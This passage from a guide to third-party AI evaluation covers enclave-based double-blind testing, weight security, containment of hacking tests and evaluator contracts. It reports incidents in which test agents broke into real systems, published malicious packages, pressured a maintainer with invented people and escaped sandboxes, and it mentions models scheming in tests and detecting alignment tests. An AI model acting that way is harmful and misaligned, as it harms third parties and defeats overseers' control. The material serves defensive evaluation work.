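A SOC 2 report does not correspond to any of these levels. An organisation with a clean report could still have no defence against a state that bribes its administrator.

A second copy of the weights also increases the laboratory's risk of theft. If the laboratory had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year and the nonprofit had a 5% chance, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6%. The laboratory's spending on its own defences would not reduce the risk of theft from the nonprofit. A laboratory can therefore reasonably refuse to send weights to an evaluator whose defences are weaker than its own, and the evaluator should be glad not to have them. This risk should not count against white-box work on the laboratory's own systems, because the weights stay where they are.

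### Closing down access

When an evaluation ends, the evaluator may still have user accounts, API keys, open sessions and shared folders. It should start its closing checklist on the first day and add to it whenever it creates a new account or folder. After revoking a key, it can send one harmless request with the old key and keep the error message as proof.

Under the one-business-day limit for leavers, the account of someone who resigns at five on Friday afternoon could stay open until the end of Monday. With single sign-on, the nonprofit can close most accounts within minutes, and it should do so before the person leaves the building. Closing the main account may not cancel API keys the person created, so these need a separate check.

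The seven-year default for keeping leftover data in OpenAI's 2026 rules would be a poor fit for an evaluator with hazardous transcripts. OpenAI's right to inspect the evaluator ends a year after the contract does, so the transcripts could stay on a nonprofit's servers for about six more years with nobody entitled to check on them. The rules let the contract set a different period, and the evaluator should ask for a much shorter one.

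Ordinary deletion often leaves a file's contents on the disk. Both documents refer to NIST SP 800-88, a US guide to erasing storage media, whose methods include overwriting the data and destroying the disk. Neither method is practical for cloud storage, where the customer has no direct access to the disk. The evaluator can instead encrypt a project's files with a key used for nothing else and later destroy that key, a method called cryptographic erasure. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any in backups.

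The nonprofit can prove that it destroyed the encryption key by giving the laboratory the log entry from its key management service, but it can't prove that nobody saved an unencrypted copy of the transcripts beforehand. Download logs and a signed statement from each researcher make such a copy less likely. A laboratory that wants more certainty has to keep the transcripts on its own servers from the start.

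Deleting the transcripts also means that nobody can check whether the nonprofit graded them correctly, and the laboratory could dispute a published score without fear of contradiction. One solution is for the laboratory to keep the transcripts while the nonprofit keeps a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long transcript, but it would let both sides confirm years later that a transcript is the original.

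## Running tests without taking custody of the model

An evaluator that sends its tests to the laboratory's servers and takes away only the results has much less to protect than one that holds a copy of the model. In the simplest arrangement, the laboratory hosts the restricted model and gives the evaluator an interface to it. But the laboratory can then read the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator cannot independently verify which model answered them.

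Much of the practical work on both problems comes from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, free software for studying data or models that their owners keep private. The UK government page *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes how a researcher can send a question to a server without seeing the information on it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* traces its approach to structured transparency, a 2020 framework that divides the problem into five parts.

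### The five parts of structured transparency

Input privacy means each side can contribute data to a calculation without showing it to the other. In a model test, the laboratory contributes the weights and the evaluator contributes the questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, can hide both.

Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the results to the private inputs. Suppose an evaluator asks how many training documents mention a virus, then repeats the question with one document left out. If the count falls by one, that document mentions the virus. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise. A calculation *M* satisfies it, with privacy parameter ε, if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*:

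P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives more privacy but noisier answers. The noise usually added to a count is within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time, so a true count of 60 will usually be reported to within 3 when ε is 1, but only to within 30 when ε is 0.1. An evaluator could average away the noise by repeating a query, so the laboratory also has to limit the number of queries. The method suits counts of documents or conversations, but it does little to protect a model's architecture, because it hides individual records in a dataset and the architecture isn't one of them.

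Input verification means checking that a test uses the right inputs. A laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights, and the evaluator can compare it with the hash of the weights being tested.

Output verification means checking that the result came from the agreed calculation. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so OpenMined's pilots with laboratories have used enclaves instead.

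Flow governance determines who may run what and who receives the results. In practice, both sides approve each query in advance and the software keeps a log.

### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the process in detail. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it, so the machine's owner cannot read it.

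The system also hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. This is called attestation. The report includes a random number chosen by the evaluator, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The evaluator sends its questions only if every hash matches the one it expects. To know which hashes to expect, the evaluator needs software that anyone can rebuild from public source code into an identical file.

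Using an enclave still requires trusting the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer, which could defeat it together. An enclave will also run a program that copies the questions to the laboratory, so both sides need to inspect the code, but parts of it may be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide some of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

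### A white-box experiment, step by step

Suppose the virology nonprofit tested a helpful-only model, which scored 40%, and could not tell why from the raw chain of thought. The nonprofit would have a good reason to request activations, to see whether the model internally distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it would not need to receive the activations themselves.

1. The laboratory provides a mock model with the same interface as the real one but meaningless weights.
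2. The nonprofit writes and tests its code on the mock. The code shows the model all 800 questions, each with a proposed answer that is correct half the time, and records the activations at every layer. For each layer, it trains a simple classifier, or probe, on 400 questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then tests it on the other 400.
3. The nonprofit submits the code and specifies the results it wants, which are one accuracy figure per layer.
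4. The laboratory checks that nothing else can get out. It would reject a debugging option that saved raw activations to the results file.
5. Once both sides approve, the laboratory runs the code on its own hardware with the real model.
6. The software releases the accuracy figures, logs the run and deletes the activations.

If the model has 60 layers with 8,000 values each, the activations at a single position in each of the 800 prompts would fill 768 megabytes. The results are 60 numbers, so limiting the output to a few kilobytes would be a useful backstop if the reviewer missed something.

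Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would suggest that the model has information that it doesn't use in its answers. The nonprofit must decide beforehand how to choose a layer, because the best of 60 useless probes could easily reach 56% by luck.

The evaluator mainly loses flexibility. It can't look through the activations for a pattern it did not anticipate, or notice that a formatting error spoiled 50 of the prompts, and each new idea needs another round of review.

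### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined first tried a similar procedure on training data, with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a search of more than 200,000 private documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data, and EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it and inspected the results. The search flagged roughly 60 documents, but the evaluator received only a summary.

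The procedure worked better than the search. For the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search found 79% of the relevant ones. For respiratory syncytial virus, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. OpenMined could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a laboratory's real training data would see only a low count and might find it reassuring. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a method works before running it remotely. The demonstration also gave the evaluator no proof that EleutherAI had run the agreed search on the promised data.

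The first pilot with a frontier laboratory took place in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the small public model GPT-2 in place of a Claude model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and writing the test and agreeing to it took the rest. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither put a real secret at risk, and the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture.

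In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real confidential material. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts from a reserve held by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

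AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work. The partners published no safety score for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

The pilot could not prove the claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

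Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. There is no sign that it looked at the prompts, and the pilot made this much harder than an ordinary interface would. But an evaluator would still have had to trust Google.

The pilot did little to reduce AVERI's security burden, because AVERI ended up with a model's answers to prompts about weapons. An evaluator that wants less sensitive material to protect should grade the answers inside the enclave too, and take away only the scores.

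### What the techniques cost

| Technique | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Roughly 5–7% more time for ordinary use; 33–38% when copying activations | Flaws in the chip or the approved code; clues from timing |
| Differential privacy | Less precise results; a limit on queries | Secrets that are not individual records |
| Hash of the weights | Almost nothing | Filters, instructions and other software around the model |
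| Zero-knowledge proof | Far more computing than the test itself | Anything the agreed results reveal |
| Logged and approved queries | Staff time; less freedom to explore | Anything a reviewer overlooks |

Trask and colleagues put an enclave's overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, not from their own pilot. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that the slowdown can be significant. Its size depends largely on how often the main processor and the graphics chip communicate, because the enclave must encrypt that traffic.

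White-box work involves much more of this communication. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. To copy out activations, the software has to issue each instruction separately instead of replaying a recorded sequence. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the activation tools and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave. The full setup took nearly five times as long as a normal run, but most of the delay came from the tools, which would be slow on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for the company that supplied the enclave platform. Even so, the 38% slowdown from the enclave is modest if using one persuades a laboratory to allow white-box tests.

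Model size is a harder limit. The Google pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a detail that also gives competitors a clue to the size of Flash-Lite. NVIDIA says that its newer Blackwell systems can protect up to eight linked chips. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need encrypted clusters of many machines, which they have not yet tried. The 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could reveal details of the model.

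Security researchers have found flaws in enclaves. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports on a test of Google's cloud with the same types of Intel and NVIDIA technology as the 2026 pilot. The basic protections worked as intended, but CENSUS found weaknesses that need fixing. A small evaluator can't do this kind of checking itself. Ten consultants from NCC Group, a security consultancy, spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, an enclave-based service (NCC Group, 2025). That would occupy everyone at a five-person nonprofit for 20 working days, and the review excluded the underlying confidential-computing platform.

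Hiding the questions also prevents the laboratory from seeing whether an evaluator is misusing a helpful-only model. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open language model inside an enclave to check the traffic for an agreed list of problems. The laboratory could then monitor for weapons work without gaining a general right to read the evaluator's questions. The monitor would make mistakes, so both sides would need to agree on what happens after an alarm.

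### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Attestation can show which weights were in the enclave, but customers may be using different ones. To check that they match, the laboratory would have to publish a hash of the weights it sells access to, and the enclave would have to calculate the same hash from the weights under test. Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison in the Google pilot.

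A published hash is still only the laboratory's statement about its product. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to check that statement during use, designed for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The model runs in an enclave that signs its outputs, so an outsider can check which model produced a result. A laboratory could do the same for a chatbot, but it would have to serve its customers from enclaves.

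A hash of the weights does not cover the filters or standing instructions, which can change what customers receive, so the laboratory should include those in a separate hash. The comparison can also fail for innocent reasons. For example, compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash completely, although the model may behave almost identically.

A helpful-only model's hash should not match that of the version on sale, because the laboratory trained the two differently. The evaluator would need a record of how the laboratory made one from the other, and would probably have to take that record on trust. For Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, matching hashes could confirm that the underlying model is the same, if the two differ only outside the weights.

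Without any of this, an evaluator can run the same harmless questions through the test interface and an ordinary account, using the same settings. A large difference in scores would be a reason to ask questions. Small differences are easy to miss. If the two models behave differently on 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and then has to distinguish that difference from the normal variation between answers. At a minimum, the laboratory should state in writing exactly which version it provided and tell the evaluator if the version on sale changes before the report comes out.

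### Who should host the test

An interface hosted by the laboratory is the quickest to arrange. The weights stay on the laboratory's servers, which already run the largest models, and its engineers can fix problems. But the laboratory can read the test questions, and it controls the schedule and the evidence about which model ran.

A neutral host could run an enclave for many laboratories and evaluators, so a small nonprofit would not have to build or check its own. Hurel and colleagues also recommend shared arrangements for secure access. However, the laboratory would have to send its weights to another organisation's building, where an attacker with physical access to the machines might get past the encryption. The host would also hold several laboratories' most valuable secrets, making it an attractive target.

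Stolen weights are a more serious loss than leaked test questions, because an evaluator can write new questions but a laboratory can't undo the theft. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to keep the hardware and for a neutral party to verify the enclave by rebuilding its software from source and checking its attestation reports. This arrangement would have fixed one of the main weaknesses of the Google pilot without moving the model.

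*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the layer that would let evaluators study a model's internals has been designed but not yet built or tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also finds a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what laboratories have put in place.

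The virology nonprofit does not need to wait for that infrastructure. Its questions are harmless and replaceable, so it can use an interface the laboratory hosts and ask for a hash of each version it tests. An enclave is more worthwhile for a government institute with classified questions, or for a benchmark organisation that must keep its prompts secret.

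## Keeping reduced-safeguard tests contained

Keeping a model on the laboratory's servers protects its weights, but it doesn't limit what the model does once an evaluator connects it to tools. The virology questions carry almost no risk of this kind, because the model only writes answers and a script scores them. A test of hacking ability carries more risk, because the evaluator runs the model as an agent that issues commands and reads the results over hundreds of steps, trying to break into a computer. If the agent can reach the internet, it may try to break into a stranger's computer, even when nothing has leaked and everyone involved is honest.

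Most of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, usually with the misuse filters off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the filters on its public models would have blocked the attacks it found. The models in those tests still had their safety training, but it did not prevent the attacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests also reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare failures are likely to occur eventually.

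### Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

On 4 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in tests run by outside evaluators. One was at AISI, which had set seven models the same kind of challenge, in 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' misuse classifiers.

The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test machine, and within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

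OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. It used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network, which OpenAI says the task did not require. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of its test environment. The prompt named some systems as off limits but did not say what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

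### An open connection at Irregular

The other incident was at the security firm Irregular, which told OpenAI about it on 29 July. This test was supposed to be isolated, and the models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, but its name matched a real web domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

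Anthropic had already found the same problem in its own tests. After OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, models had used Irregular's environment to break into the real systems of three organisations. In some of these runs, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

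Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. Tests that Irregular built had therefore been reaching the internet for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

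Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because of a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story that US Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted. The story does not name the testing company.

The cases at Irregular should not count as independent failures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three separate scenarios. On either account, one tester's mistake affected several laboratories, which is a risk when the whole industry relies on a few evaluators.

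### Failures in the laboratories' own tests

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's report shows that the company missed signs of suspicious behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found that its models had used several misconfigurations, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. The company concluded that it needed several layers of defence but had largely relied on one, the configuration of the environment.

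OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that when the company had its strongest models attack its new offline environments, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. An evaluator with a handful of staff should assume that its own environment has gaps too.

### When a test needs the internet

One reason to allow internet access is that a test run offline may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. Attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without it.

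The rules have nevertheless moved towards working offline. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs more, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. AISI no longer treats internet access as the default and requires a justification each time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict allowlist of the only addresses an agent may contact, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

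An allowlist of addresses might not have prevented the most serious part of AISI's incident. Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code through GitHub, which agents would also use to download many legitimate tools. An evaluator that allows such a site needs to let agents read from it but block them from posting.

For a small nonprofit, it is usually safer to download the tools beforehand and copy them into the test network. Its report should say that the agent worked offline and that the score may be lower than an attacker with internet access could achieve.

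### A procedure for each test

The incidents suggest six precautions, which the evaluator and the laboratory should agree on in writing before the first run.

| Precaution | What it involves | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the agreement and in every prompt | AISI's agents had no instructions about using the internet |
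| Isolation check | Before each run, confirm that the test is sealed and the target works | Irregular's test was online, and nobody knew |
| Disposable credentials | Use logins that work only for this test and expire when it ends | At AISI, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind |
| Live monitoring | Check the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works | AISI noticed the problem up to three days late |
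| Stop conditions | List the events that end a run automatically | Claude Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that the target was real |
| Notice period | Set deadlines for telling the laboratory and anyone affected | OpenAI heard from AISI six days after the discovery |

Anthropic advises testers to phrase the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. If the claim is false, as it was at Irregular, the model may treat any real system it finds as part of the simulation.

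Stating a model's limits clearly is still weak protection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. Asking a model beforehand whether it understands the limits is therefore a poor check. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

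The isolation check has to cover every machine the agent might control. Anthropic says the open connection was on machines that Claude reached during the exercise, so a check from the machine where the agent started could have missed it. A simple check is to try to contact an outside address from each machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Before a large set of runs, Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses and try to escape. This should be done under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

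The same check should confirm that the agent can complete the task. In two of the three incidents Anthropic described in July, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, and in one of those it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets. Working targets would not have prevented every incident, because some of AISI's agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions.

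Irregular had checked its invented company name but missed the little-known real domain. It now plans to repeat the check, since people keep registering new domains. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them.

Credentials need protection from thieves as well as from the agent. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, which worked only for public models, and used up a substantial amount of credit. A stolen key to a model without misuse filters would be much more dangerous, so it should expire within hours and stay outside the environment where the agent runs. The US guidance also recommends single-use machines, so that one agent can't leave anything there for the next. Accounts an agent had opened on outside websites would remain, so the evaluator has to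 find and close those separately.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack. Irregular says ordinary security tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. If one run in 10,000 contained a real incident, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards works no better, since someone who read a random 1% of the runs Anthropic searched would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones.

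Network traffic gives a much clearer signal. In a test that should be offline, any successful connection to an outside address is a violation, whatever the agent was trying to do. A small evaluator should start with an alarm for these connections and add a monitor of the agent's reasoning later. The laboratory could run the reasoning monitor itself, because every request to the model passes through its servers, but it would then be able to read the evaluator's test.

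Stop conditions should take effect automatically. Anthropic's classifier for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. Sensible stop conditions would include outside connections, any sign in the agent's reasoning that it believes a target is real, and any failure of the monitor. The Australian guidance tells testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A five-person nonprofit can't watch its tests all night, so it should run them only when someone who can shut them down is on duty.

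The notice period is the least developed of the six. Anthropic's list of practices for testers does not include one. The company found its own three incidents on Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. That is fast for a corporate disclosure, but a company whose passwords an agent has just copied needs to know sooner. Reasonable terms would require the evaluator to phone the laboratory within an hour of stopping a run, send a written account within 24 hours, and warn anyone affected as soon as it identifies them.

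The terms should also cover near-misses, which the US agencies define as events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. A test that turns out to be online is a near-miss even if no agent used the connection. A report of one in January might have prevented break-ins at several companies. The evaluator also needs permission to warn other laboratories that use the same environment. The contract should separately specify who pays for any damage.

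### What the testers and laboratories changed

Anthropic made the most specific changes for outside evaluators. It paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices on isolation, scope and monitoring. These practices apply in full when the evaluator uses its own test environment. Applicants should expect access to depend on following them.

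AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during runs, and a review of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI, but a small nonprofit is unlikely to get that help. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

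The review OpenAI promised in August was also supposed to cover requests for internet access and expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping and notification. Those topics make up nearly the whole procedure above. The stronger containment OpenAI described in October was for its own training and testing, so an evaluator should ask for the company's current rules for outside tests before designing one.

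Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking tests safely, but it does not appear to be public yet. The company has disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with its customers. This addresses a cause Anthropic identified, a misunderstanding between the two companies about whether the test was online.

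### Would stricter vetting have prevented this?

Stricter checks on people and organisations would almost certainly have made no difference. AISI is part of the British government, and Irregular was already testing unreleased models for several leading laboratories. Nobody at either organisation misused a model or lied about who they were. A seven-year criminal record search would not have found an open network connection, and a SOC 2 audit might easily have excluded the test environment.

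A technical review of the planned test would have had a better chance of catching the problem. If a laboratory had asked AISI who would watch the agents as they worked, it would have learned that no monitoring existed for that purpose. If it had asked Irregular to show that its machines could not reach the internet, Irregular could not have done so. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

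It is less clear that the laboratories would have known to ask. Anthropic told its models that they were offline without checking, and OpenAI's own test failed the same month. The laboratories were as responsible as the evaluators for the missing standard, so it would be unfair to cite these incidents to justify stricter vetting for outsiders alone.

They are also a poor reason to prefer established testers. Few newcomers have run such tests, so the record does not show that they are safer. METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations. That is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic's first search missed an incident. A laboratory choosing between a well-known firm and a new nonprofit should ask each to show, on the day of the test, that the environment is sealed, the alarm works and someone can stop the run.

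## Negotiating the contract

The precautions for a hacking test, like everything else the two sides promise each other, are much easier to enforce if they are in the contract. Laboratories rarely publish these contracts, though OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes excerpts from its agreements with assessors. In September 2026 the company added seven principles for outside assessments, which are binding only once a contract includes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would get time before publication to fix what assessors find and could request redactions.

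Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and the Forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds conditions for evaluators who work inside laboratories. Most of these conditions also suit outside access.

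| Minimum condition | Source | Clause to check |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1 | Payment |
| The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest | AEF-1 and letter | Payment |
| No payment depends on the findings | Letter | Payment |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Letter | Review |
| Redactions are temporary and only for listed reasons | Letter | Redaction |
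| The evaluator can disclose its access and the terms of the evaluation | Letter | Confidentiality |
| The laboratory does not retaliate over methods or conclusions | Letter | Liability and termination |

### Permitted use

A laboratory wants to limit the evaluator to the agreed test, so that nobody uses a helpful-only model for anything else, but the evaluator needs to be free to investigate unexpected results. If the virology nonprofit noticed the model inventing sources, it could not look into this under a contract that allowed only "running 800 virology questions".

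In its September document, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model, testable with evidence, whose risks, conditions, assumptions and limits are stated. This definition is a good basis for the permitted-use clause, which could allow the nonprofit to "test whether safeguards conceal virology knowledge, and investigate any safety-relevant behaviour found in the process". The nonprofit would still have to ask before adding tools or network access.

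The clause should also authorise named staff to try to bypass the safeguards, and should override the laboratory's ordinary terms of service for this work. Otherwise an evaluator could follow its contract and still breach those terms.

The contract should also settle who owns the tests. Under OpenAI's excerpts, the evaluator either keeps the right to use its work for research or receives a licence from OpenAI to do so. The second arrangement suggests that OpenAI owns the work, so an evaluator should attach a list of the questions and scripts it already had and bar the laboratory from training on them. The excerpts also exclude commercial uses, which could stop a for-profit tester from selling a report.

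### Confidentiality

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some safety information private. Both reasons are legitimate, but confidentiality clauses often cover much more than these reasons justify.

One of OpenAI's excerpts treats three things as confidential: what the evaluator learns about the company through the work, what the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement. Read literally, these terms would require an evaluator to get OpenAI's permission before telling readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI evidently makes exceptions, since Transluce has published the conditions of its embedded work at the company. An evaluator should get a written right to disclose who paid for the work, what access it had and for how long, and who could change the report.

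Another excerpt extends the confidentiality of outputs from unreleased models to outputs from any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. The virology nonprofit's results from a helpful-only version could therefore stay confidential even though the ordinary version is on sale. The nonprofit should get permission to publish its scores from that version before running the test.

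A third excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a reasonable limit for business information, but by then the tested model will probably be obsolete. A laboratory could also call almost anything a trade secret, so the evaluator should ask it to label trade secrets in writing when it shares them.

The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires but does not mention voluntary warnings to a government. An evaluator should ask for the right to report a serious danger immediately to a named body, such as AISI or CAISI.

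Good internal confidentiality practices can help an evaluator negotiate a narrower clause. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A five-person nonprofit could offer a version with two or three levels.

### Review and redaction

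A laboratory has good reason to see a draft of an evaluator's report, because the evaluator can't always tell which details are secret or would help an attacker. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But its contract excerpt requires "review and approval in writing" without setting a deadline or listing acceptable reasons for refusal. Under that wording, a laboratory could suppress a report by never answering.

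OpenAI has approved some reports with uncomfortable findings, including Apollo Research's on o1, which described the model scheming in tests. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't know about reports that OpenAI never approved. A veto isn't essential. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about its safety.

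The contract should treat secrets, factual errors and conclusions differently. The laboratory should be able to insist on removing a secret or a dangerous detail. If it thinks the evaluator has made a factual error, it should be able to propose a correction, but the evaluator should decide whether to accept it. It should have no power over conclusions, though it can publish a reply. A suitable clause might read:

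"The laboratory may require the evaluator to remove specific passages that would themselves reveal information in the listed categories, and must give a reason for each. It may comment on anything else, but the evaluator decides what to publish. If the laboratory has not replied within 15 business days, the evaluator may publish."

The words "would themselves reveal" matter because the usual grounds for redaction are broad. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A laboratory could argue that any report of a jailbreak affects security. Under the narrower wording, it could remove the prompt that defeated the safeguards but not the sentence "The safeguards failed in 18 of 20 attempts."

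Even a justified redaction can make a report misleading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against 0% of the comparison samples. If OpenAI had redacted everything about the reasoning, readers would have seen the correct answers without the signs that the model may have recognised the test.

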